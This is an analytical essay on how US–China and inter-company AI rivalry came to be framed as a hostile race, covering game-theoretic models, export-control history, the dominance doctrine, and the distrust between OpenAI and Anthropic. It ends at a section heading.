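# Hostile framing of rival AI developers and nations, and whether it can be reversed

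## What is a hostile framing, and when has it outlived its cause?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. They are usually called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, while their governments compete over trade, military strength and influence abroad. Executives and officials on each side often describe the other as dishonest, reckless or bent on domination, and they cite that description when they want to build faster, share less or block a regulation. These descriptions may not fade when the competition eases or shifts to something else. Whether they do affects whether these rivals could ever agree on how to handle a technology that many of their own experts consider dangerous.

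A hostile framing is a standing description of a rival as ill-intentioned, through which people interpret whatever the rival does next. Suppose two companies compete to sell AI models to hospitals, and each would be glad to see the other fail. This is only competition until the head of the first company tells her staff that nobody should trust the second with such a powerful technology. A month later, the second company publishes its safety test results. An employee who missed the warning might judge the results on their merits. One who believed it may ask what the company is trying to hide, and would have asked the same thing if it had published nothing.

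The conflict over hospital contracts is the underlying competition, and it would exist even if the two companies thought well of each other. Dislike is different again: an engineer can find the rival's chief executive insufferable and still believe his figures. The hard case is accurate threat assessment, because the head of the first company may be right. Perhaps the second company did once conceal a failed test. An assessment of that threat can be every bit as alarming as a hostile framing, but it refers to particular conduct, and the person making it can say what evidence would change her mind. (Psychologists who study "enemy images" have looked at why people so often cannot.)

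Real statements tend to mix a substantive worry with a hostile framing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on how China sees AI: "they view it as a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop." The worry about population control has substance. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing China, calls it reasonable to fear that AI far beyond human ability could make totalitarian rule permanent. The words "full stop" turn the worry into a framing because they rule out in advance that China might want AI for anything else.

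People can also favour an all-out effort against China without any hostile framing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for such an effort rests on four assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control over everyone else. The third is that a nation's security therefore depends on who builds AGI first, and the fourth is that some other country is already racing to build it or will probably start to. None of these requires the rival to be wicked, because a state with that much power would threaten its neighbours whatever its intentions were when it gained that power.

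### A race in the incentives and people who are racing

The race narrative is the claim that AI development is a contest which one country or company will win and the others lose. Countries and companies compete over many technologies without such a narrative. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the United States does not build its car policy around winning a "car race" with China, and that the most important races were for particular weapons in wartime, above all the atomic bomb. Whether the race narrative fits AI therefore depends largely on whether AI is more like cars or the bomb. Analysts at oiip, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, take a view close to the second, describing AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" between the two leading powers, the United States and China.

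The fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that going fast is the best selfish move. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, asks readers to picture chess champions playing fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but any of them who wants a prize has chosen a bad strategy. The essay's title comes from a second picture, in which several cities strain to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A neighboring city's effort is a poor reason to want the biggest horse in one's own square.

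Her distinction matters because people use the race to excuse moving fast even when it greatly harms others. They also use it to excuse giving up on persuading the other side to slow down, because the prize supposedly makes that side impossible to persuade. Neither excuse holds just because people are racing; the incentives themselves must form a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the point in numbers. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table shows what one of them gets. The numbers only rank the outcomes from best to worst.

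| One country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Usual view: race | 4 | 2 |
| Revised view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Revised view: race | 3 | 1 |

The usual view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), even though both would do better if both held back than if both raced. In the revised view, a mutual race is worth less because of its dangers, and a solo victory is worth less because AGI may not bring lasting dominance. Racing then gains a country nothing if its rival holds back, but still gains it something if the rival races. A supporter of racing could fairly object that, on these numbers, racing is never the worse choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that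 a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

Hostile framing matters far more in the revised version, where racing is the better choice only if the rival races too, than in the usual one. A government's decision then depends on what it expects the rival to do, and a leader convinced that the rival is bent on domination is unlikely to expect restraint. In the usual version, racing is always the better choice, so a government will race whether or not it trusts the other side.

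Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, as research groups competed for scarce talent and states such as China announced ambitions to lead the world in AI. A year later, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) added that the race reduces precaution and dialogue whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, not falling behind, because that perception would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

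If these warnings are right, proving that no race exists does not by itself remove the harm, because people who believe in a race will act on that belief. Better information can correct a mistaken belief about a rival, but a real race will continue even among fully informed people until someone changes their incentives.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can also frighten each other without either meaning harm. In a security dilemma, steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both arm. Export controls on chips are an example. They limit which advanced processors American firms may sell abroad, and Washington has used them to slow Chinese AI development. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a snowball effect in which the United States takes harsher measures to protect its lead and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan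 Strait. Washington could then see China's response as confirmation that the controls were needed.

AI lends itself to this more than some older weapons did. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that measurements of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Each side has to guess how strong the other is and how it plans to use that strength. They add that the mere possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world could set off an intense dilemma. They also note that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start once the race narrative takes hold.

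A hostile framing attributes a rival's conduct to the rival's character, while a security dilemma attributes it to the rival's situation. For example, developers have accused competitors of using ordinary customer access for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation can let a trailing developer cheaply recover part of a leader's advantage. One executive may see a breach of contract by a firm that is short of chips, and want tighter access controls. Another may see proof that the firm's people are thieves. Both may be correct about what happened, but the second executive's view could easily persist after the copying stops.

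### Beliefs, speech and institutions

A hostile framing can exist in people's private beliefs, in their public statements, and in the laws, budgets and careers they build on it. One of these often changes without the others.

Public statements are a poor guide to what speakers believe. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race narrative probably believe it and that others may be deliberately inflating the Chinese threat, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* likewise finds both true believers with legitimate concerns and people seeking government contracts and looser regulation. It quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits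 from making it, but because of that benefit, a listener cannot tell from a speech whether the speaker would drop the hostility if it stopped being useful.

Rhetoric can also change quickly. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how the leading laboratories and their investors shifted over about two years from stressing benefits to all of humanity to presenting AI as a zero-sum game. Companies that changed their tone that fast could presumably change it back just as fast, which is a reason not to give much weight to a friendly speech.

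Laws and budgets are slower to change. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the arms-race narrative as a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Lawfare reports that the executive branch's AI Action Plan makes dominance in a global race its primary goal, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the integration of AI into various military systems, arguing that "speed wins". Such an order stays in force until someone rescinds it, even if its author changes his mind about China. By then there may be offices with staff to pay and officials whose expertise is in the threat.

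Policy can also soften while the rhetoric stays hostile. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US repeatedly loosened its chip controls, including by allowing Nvidia's H200 processors to be shipped to China under certain conditions, while American leaders kept speaking of a race. They take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in one. But the motive may have been commercial. Phenomenal World (2025) had already described the consensus behind the controls as breaking down, because American technology executives had reached the limits of what they could earn under them and the Trump administration now wanted to export American chips and models around the world. On that account, the rules could change without anyone in Washington viewing China more favorably.

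### Persistence and reversal

A hostile framing has persisted if it survives after the competition that produced it has ended, eased or changed in kind. Showing this requires evidence that the competition changed and that the framing did not. Suppose the second company in the example gives up on hospitals and sells only to banks. If the first company's staff still call it untrustworthy five years later, with no fresh grounds, the framing has persisted. If the two companies are still bidding for the same hospitals, the staff's distrust is not evidence of persistence, however strong it is.

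It is harder to say that "the competition" between countries has changed, because they compete in more than one way. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a view of national AI competition as a pentathlon, with five contests: to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to spread it through the economy, to dominate the global AI market, and to manage its large-scale risks. The United States and China could agree on managing the risks and still compete over the rest. Anyone who claims that hostility has outlasted its cause therefore has to specify which cause they mean.

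Reversal is a lasting fall in hostile framing that shows in beliefs and policy as well as in tone. A cordial summit does not meet this definition, nor does relaxing a chip rule to raise export revenue. Better evidence would be confidential surveys or internal papers in which officials judge the rival less harshly, together with repealed restrictions and budgets moved to other purposes. The change should also last through the next dispute, because people who still believe the old explanation tend to return to it then.

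Both claims are very hard to establish while a competition is still running. For one thing, the hostile framing may still be accurate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues still doubted that there was a race in October 2026, noting that China was not obviously talking or behaving like a racer, "at any rate in public". That qualification is important because a government racing in secret might look much the same from outside, so an observer in Washington could consider the evidence and still be suspicious.

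Hostile framing can also change the competition it describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, which makes the prediction of a race self-fulfilling. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, report a similar charge from critics, who say that cold-war language about AI produces self-reinforcing militarisation. If this happens, an exaggerated description becomes accurate, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether the threat or the belief in it came first. The clearest evidence on whether hostile framing outlives its cause therefore has to come from rivalries in which the original quarrel is over and the dates are known.

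## How did AI come to be described as a contest between America and China?

The United States and China are still competing over AI, so their rivalry cannot yet show whether hostile framing outlasts its cause. The rivalry's history is short, though, and most of the steps can be dated. The closest thing to a test so far came in 2025, when the US government reversed much of its chip policy but kept describing AI as a race.

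### A Chinese plan and an American alarm

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI strategy, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage" in the technology. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) that a vice minister considered the plan a major step towards making the country a global leader in science. The competitive language was in China's own plan and did not have to come from Americans, although a government can want to be first in a technology without wanting to dominate anyone with it.

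DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) appeared twelve days after the release of China's AI plan and called it "seminal". According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race stem from the plan and its goal of world leadership by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, soon described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

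Competitive language about AI predates the plan, though. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for the "competition frame", which they defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more countries or companies. Phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" counted. They then sorted each use by its purpose, which was to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change in it, or to criticise the frame itself.

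The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. This share is an imperfect measure of fear of China, because the frame also covered rivalry between companies, and the share could fall if journalists found other things to write about AI. Most uses of the frame were explanatory, although a growing share served to motivate or criticise. In America, people from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to call for change. Abroad, members of the French and Russian governments did so most often. China's government used it this way less often, but the search covered three English-language outlets, which would miss most of what Chinese officials say at home. CSET called the findings provisional, and the articles stop before the American chip controls and ChatGPT.

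By 2018, China was the clear opponent. That year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind. Two years earlier, as Transformer points out, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government, but by 2018 he had a more pressing need to persuade Washington.

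He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a Wired article of October 2018 and place it within a wider shift in American policy. The National Security Strategy of 2017 had already named China a "strategic competitor", and relations between the two countries were worsening over many issues besides AI. Executives who warned about China were therefore speaking to officials who had begun to agree with them for other reasons, so the industry was not solely responsible for what followed.

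In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". The commissioners called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the United States moved from restricting particular firms to these broader controls, which made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable.

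According to a WIRED investigation that Transformer cites, much of the work behind the controls originated with a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked for Schmidt's commission. So CSET had employed both people who helped design the controls and researchers who warned that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety.

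### How the race acquired a finish line

A contest over "leadership" in AI has no obvious end, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some officials came to believe this one would end. They thought AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate everyone else permanently.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and reconstruct its reasoning. According to the doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Progress will then speed up, and the leader's margin will keep growing because better systems do better research. The leader will use that margin to build weapons that nobody else can match, such as coordinated drone swarms or cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. It will then be able to force every other AI programme to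 stop.

If all of that is right, a lead of a few months justifies almost any sacrifice, and slowing the rival down is as useful as speeding up. The doctrine was therefore a strong argument for denying China chips. It also depends on the winners being able to control what they have built. People who expect advanced AI to escape human control accept much of the rest, but they don't think winning the race would protect the winner.

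Two essays published in 2024 brought this view to a wide audience. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente" of allied countries that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. The entente would then let authoritarian countries share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront them with a superior military if they did not. The same year, as Rendall and colleagues note, a congressional advisory body on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

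Not everyone in Washington saw AI as a race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the congressional hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies an "AI nationalism" built on the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker used China as an unattractive example to warn against state-driven regulation, an argument that hardly depends on China being ahead, or even close.

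Biden's senior officials had a more specific concern. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with them "came back to China", and that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. This was the reporters' own summary, which no official endorsed by name, but it fits what the administration had done with chips.

### Who promoted the race, and what they stood to gain

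*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies and their allies used the race narrative to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The Transformer article draws on that paper and was written by one of the four. It discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the centre where the reporter is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that was until recently called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND, which appear in the article among the groups that shaped Biden's policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The reporter is somewhat more credible on the promoters' role because she includes her own funder's grantees among them, but both the critics and some of the promoters of the race narrative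 have received money from the same foundation.

Defence contractors gained most directly. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang told the new president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War."

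AI developers and their investors began using China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar message against state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including data centre construction and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the company's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, merging economic and security goals into an arms race is a critical asset for American firms because it brings them government patronage.

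These interests conflict. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company presents its preferred policy as the way to win. A desire for profit can explain why both find the race a useful argument, but not why the government chooses one policy over the other.

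After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He stood to gain if people believed him, but that doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who sincerely expected a vast expansion of computing would have made the same investments. The sincerity of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is harder to judge. According to The New Yorker, he was warning American intelligence officials as early as 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

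### The policy changed and the race stayed

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1, which rivalled American systems and, by most accounts, cost far less to build. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, an R Street Institute essay that favours the race framing, recalls that people called the release a "Sputnik moment" because it challenged America's sense of superiority. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies".

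The new administration soon had a different idea of winning. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If AGI is not close, there is much less reason to keep China from reaching it first. Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and would rather China ran its AI on American chips than built its own. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the language of a race for global dominance but applied it to this new goal. That December, Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China.

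| | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| What it means to win | Reaching AGI before China does | Having the world run on American technology |
| Main method | Denying China advanced chips | Exporting American chips, software and standards |
| View of AGI | Senior officials increasingly worried that it was near | Officials disagree, and some dismiss the idea |
| Company closest to the policy on chips | Anthropic | Nvidia |

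*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, published by AI Frontiers, distinguishes a military race from an economic one, which fits this change fairly well. A government preparing for a war fought with AI weapons has good reason to guard its best systems closely. One that wants economic supremacy is in something more like a race to secure oil. Both can say they are winning the AI race, even though the first should treat a chip sale to China as a loss and the second may treat it as a gain.

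The idea of a race seems to have persisted. Officials kept describing one after they had abandoned the main reason for it and reversed the policy that followed from it. In September 2026, Trump was still writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Zuckerberg was also still making his argument in August 2026, eight years after his Senate testimony, when he urged action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

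This falls short of proof because the underlying competition never stopped. In 2025 Washington changed its account of what winning would bring, but Chinese companies were still competing with American ones, both armed forces were still buying AI, and Rhodium Group described the contest as escalating. If the rivalry is a pentathlon, as RAND describes it, the Trump administration had only decided that a different event mattered most. Zuckerberg also faced Chinese competitors and possible regulation on both occasions, so his consistency needs no special explanation. The officials who dropped the AGI argument were mostly not the ones who had made it, and nobody has shown that any individual continued to fear China after losing a reason to.

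"Race" and "hostile framing" are separate things. Some reactions in 2026 suggest that hostile framing can persist even when a government sells its rival good chips. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to stop Americans building data centres, and that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were falling for it. He treated a proposal for cooperation as part of the threat. Around the same time, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, so the hostility was not uniform even within Washington.

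The change of policy supports the narrower conclusion that the race narrative does not depend on any one belief about what the winner gets. Officials who are persuaded that AGI is far away, or that its first owner would not rule the world, may change their chip policy without changing how they talk about China.

### How the contest looks from China

He and Heeks report that Chinese officials criticise American limits on technology and investment as "cold war mentality" and have vowed to counter "containment". China officially rejects talk of a new cold war as a smear by "some political forces in the US", but He and Heeks think that China's own repeated use of the term probably helps to spread it.

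*What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025), a Global Times column by a senior editor at the Communist Party's People's Daily, made the argument more bluntly. It said that Americans had feared China since the Cold War, that AI was the latest focus of that fear, and that their real fear was of losing hegemony. The column compared the chip controls to CoCom, the Western body that kept advanced technology from communist countries during the Cold War, and predicted that they too would become obsolete.

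He has a point about CoCom, which did target China. But the column is also a good example of hostile framing. It presents China as "clearly a defensive power" and treats American worries about Chinese military AI as evidence of America's aggressive intentions. A reader who accepts this can dismiss any warning about Chinese weapons as evidence against whoever gives it. The column also contrasts Chinese AI for healthcare with American AI for war, which leaves out China's military work on AI. Chinese military experts have described AI-enabled combat capability as "a focal point in major power competition", and China's armed forces have been moving towards what they call "intelligentized warfare".

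China's civilian plans are less warlike. The *Opinion of the State Council* on the "AI+" initiative sets out a plan to integrate AI with every part of the economy and society, including industry, consumption and public welfare. Transformer reports that the document does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular one. This may sound more dramatic in translation than it is, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

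Some scholars in China and Hong Kong reject the race framing. Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, call "AI race" a misnomer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that seeing AI as a race leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive moves. Xiao thinks AI makes this worse because a malfunction can look like an attack. If a faulty system disrupted another country's network, officials who already expected hostility might never seriously consider that it was an accident. These essays are in English and partly for foreign readers, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe in private. They do show that a Chinese academic can publicly argue against the race.

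American rhetoric can make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the US AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. One Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes how one country's race narrative can weaken people in the other who want to slow down. The hostility also affects individual researchers. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Beijing has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that the Americans might detain them or press them for secrets.

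### Is the race real?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. He still accepts that the countries compete over AI, and he finds it plausible that a leader could at some point become impossible to catch. Other academics have since joined him. In June 2026, Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology of essays against the zero-sum framing.

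China's spending and chip policy mostly support him. Its government has made no concerted attempt to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a state-led drive for AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of its leading developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin adds that when Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy the chips. As of spring 2026, none appeared to have been sold. Beijing would be unlikely to turn away the best chips on offer if it were desperate to reach AGI first, but it might do so to become independent of American suppliers.

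Defenders of the race framing can reply that intentions change. The chief executive of Alibaba has called AGI his company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues cite a planned Chinese investment of a trillion yuan in AI and robotics. Aschenbrenner, the most prominent advocate of racing in 2024, wrote of what would follow "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". He was making a prediction about China, so he and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed less about the facts at the time than it seems. They differ mainly over whether American racing would prepare the United States for China's mobilisation or cause it.

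A second defence rests on military use and does not depend on belief in AGI. In a 2018 article that He and Heeks discuss, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that China and Russia were investing in AI to shift the balance of power, and that the United States could lose its superiority by taking it for granted. Graylin calls the military concern legitimate but doubts that having the newest model gives a country much military advantage. Armed forces need systems that have been tested, certified and built into their operations, and American certification can take more than a year. This is a reason to doubt that whoever trains the best model wins, but it does not rule out military competition, since Graylin also thinks Chinese agencies can certify and deploy AI faster.

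American critics also say that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to theft, particularly large-scale distillation of American models. Graylin replies that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, that nearly every laboratory distils its competitors' models, and that the American company Cursor built its own model on top of China's Kimi K2.5. These points don't refute the charge, because some researchers in a country with plenty of talent may still copy, and Kimi's developers had released their model for others to use. But the charge is hard to reconcile with the dominance doctrine. If a trailing company can close most of the gap by querying the leader's product, the lead will not last unless the leader stops selling access.

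Graylin estimates that America's lead over China in AI had shrunk to two or three months by early 2026, from 12 to 14 months, despite years of export controls. Supporters of racing take a gap that small to mean that the United States could lose at any time, but Graylin thinks it shows that no lead is worth much, because the other side will soon catch up. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

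The critics' case has also shifted. Much of the earlier literature that He and Heeks review argued that China was too far behind to be a serious threat, citing figures such as 61 notable AI models from the United States against 15 from China. It compared the alarm to the Cold War "missile gap", which turned out not to exist. By 2026 critics were arguing that China was too close behind for a lead to matter. Both arguments may have been right at the time, but supporters of the race could fairly complain that critics seem to treat any gap, large or small, as a reason not to race.

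Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how AI research develops. Aschenbrenner thought that during a rapid intelligence explosion, with AI systems improving their successors, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence and doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive. The dominance doctrine predicts just such an advantage, and that possibility has become harder to dismiss. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible in the role that AI coding agents now play in building AI.

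Graylin offers a different model, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself and risks ending up with nothing, while China catches hares by spreading practical AI through its economy. The comparison works only if one country cannot build superintelligence alone. Supporters of the dominance doctrine believe one can, so they have no reason to accept the comparison. Graylin's case would be stronger if it rested on safety, since neither country can be confident of controlling superintelligence once it has it.

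Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute thinks the answer also depends on what kind of rivalry this is. It mattered enormously who built the atomic bomb first in the Second World War, but coming second or third may have mattered much less in the Cold War. To call AI a race, then, one has to believe that it will be an even greater weapon than the bomb and that the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival. Evidence about the technology can support or undermine only the first belief. The second is a judgement about the rival, which people who already see China as an enemy will find much easier to make.

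## Why do rival AI companies distrust one another, and did a shared alarm change that?

OpenAI and Anthropic, now the two leading American AI companies, were both founded by people who distrusted the top developer of the time. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the most prominent AI laboratory. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit alternative. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

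Part of this fear applied to any company close to building AGI, not just Google, because AGI could give its owner enormous power. OpenAI's founders soon applied the same argument to one another. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They wrote that they shared this fear and therefore opposed any structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk left OpenAI the next year and later founded a competitor, xAI.

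In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. According to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA, many OpenAI employees saw the move as a rebuke of Altman. Amodei had worked at OpenAI for years, so his distrust may have been better informed than any outsider's. But he was judging OpenAI as it was in 2020, and Anthropic, which was founded on that judgement, has reasons not to revisit it.

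### Hiring on the difference

One of those reasons is recruitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic's founders hoped to make the whole industry safer by adopting careful practices that others would feel pressure to copy. When a candidate joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Amodei is the only source for this effect, but it is plausible in a field where skilled researchers are scarce.

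The method can raise standards without hostility. But it requires Anthropic to be visibly better than its competitors at something, so many of its employees have already judged it better than OpenAI before they join. People who find that comparison convincing are more likely to join Anthropic, and people who find it unfair are more likely to work for OpenAI. After a few years, the two staffs could have very different opinions of each other even if nobody had changed their mind. An Anthropic employee who later decides that OpenAI is no worse also has to question her reasons for turning it down.

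Amodei's private language seems to have been harsher than his essays. Hvylya, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product. He also called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group "evil", and compared the legal fight between Altman and Musk to Hitler against Stalin. These remarks are second-hand, but they are better evidence of what he believes than an advertisement would be, because he wasn't addressing customers. The tobacco comparison is awkward, since his own company sells much the same product. It is also a hostile framing, because it implies that the rivals know about the harm and do not care.

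When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, directors spoke with Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. One former executive testified that the board considered the idea "extremely briefly". CNA reports that the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees and that they stayed angry after Altman returned days later. This looks a little like hostility outlasting its cause, but the companies were still competing for customers and researchers, which could have sustained the anger on its own.

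Distrust also led the companies to move faster. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held it back for safety research. OpenAI was considering a chat assistant for March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI down, presumably because OpenAI had heard about the project but not that Anthropic was holding it back.

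### The quarrels become public

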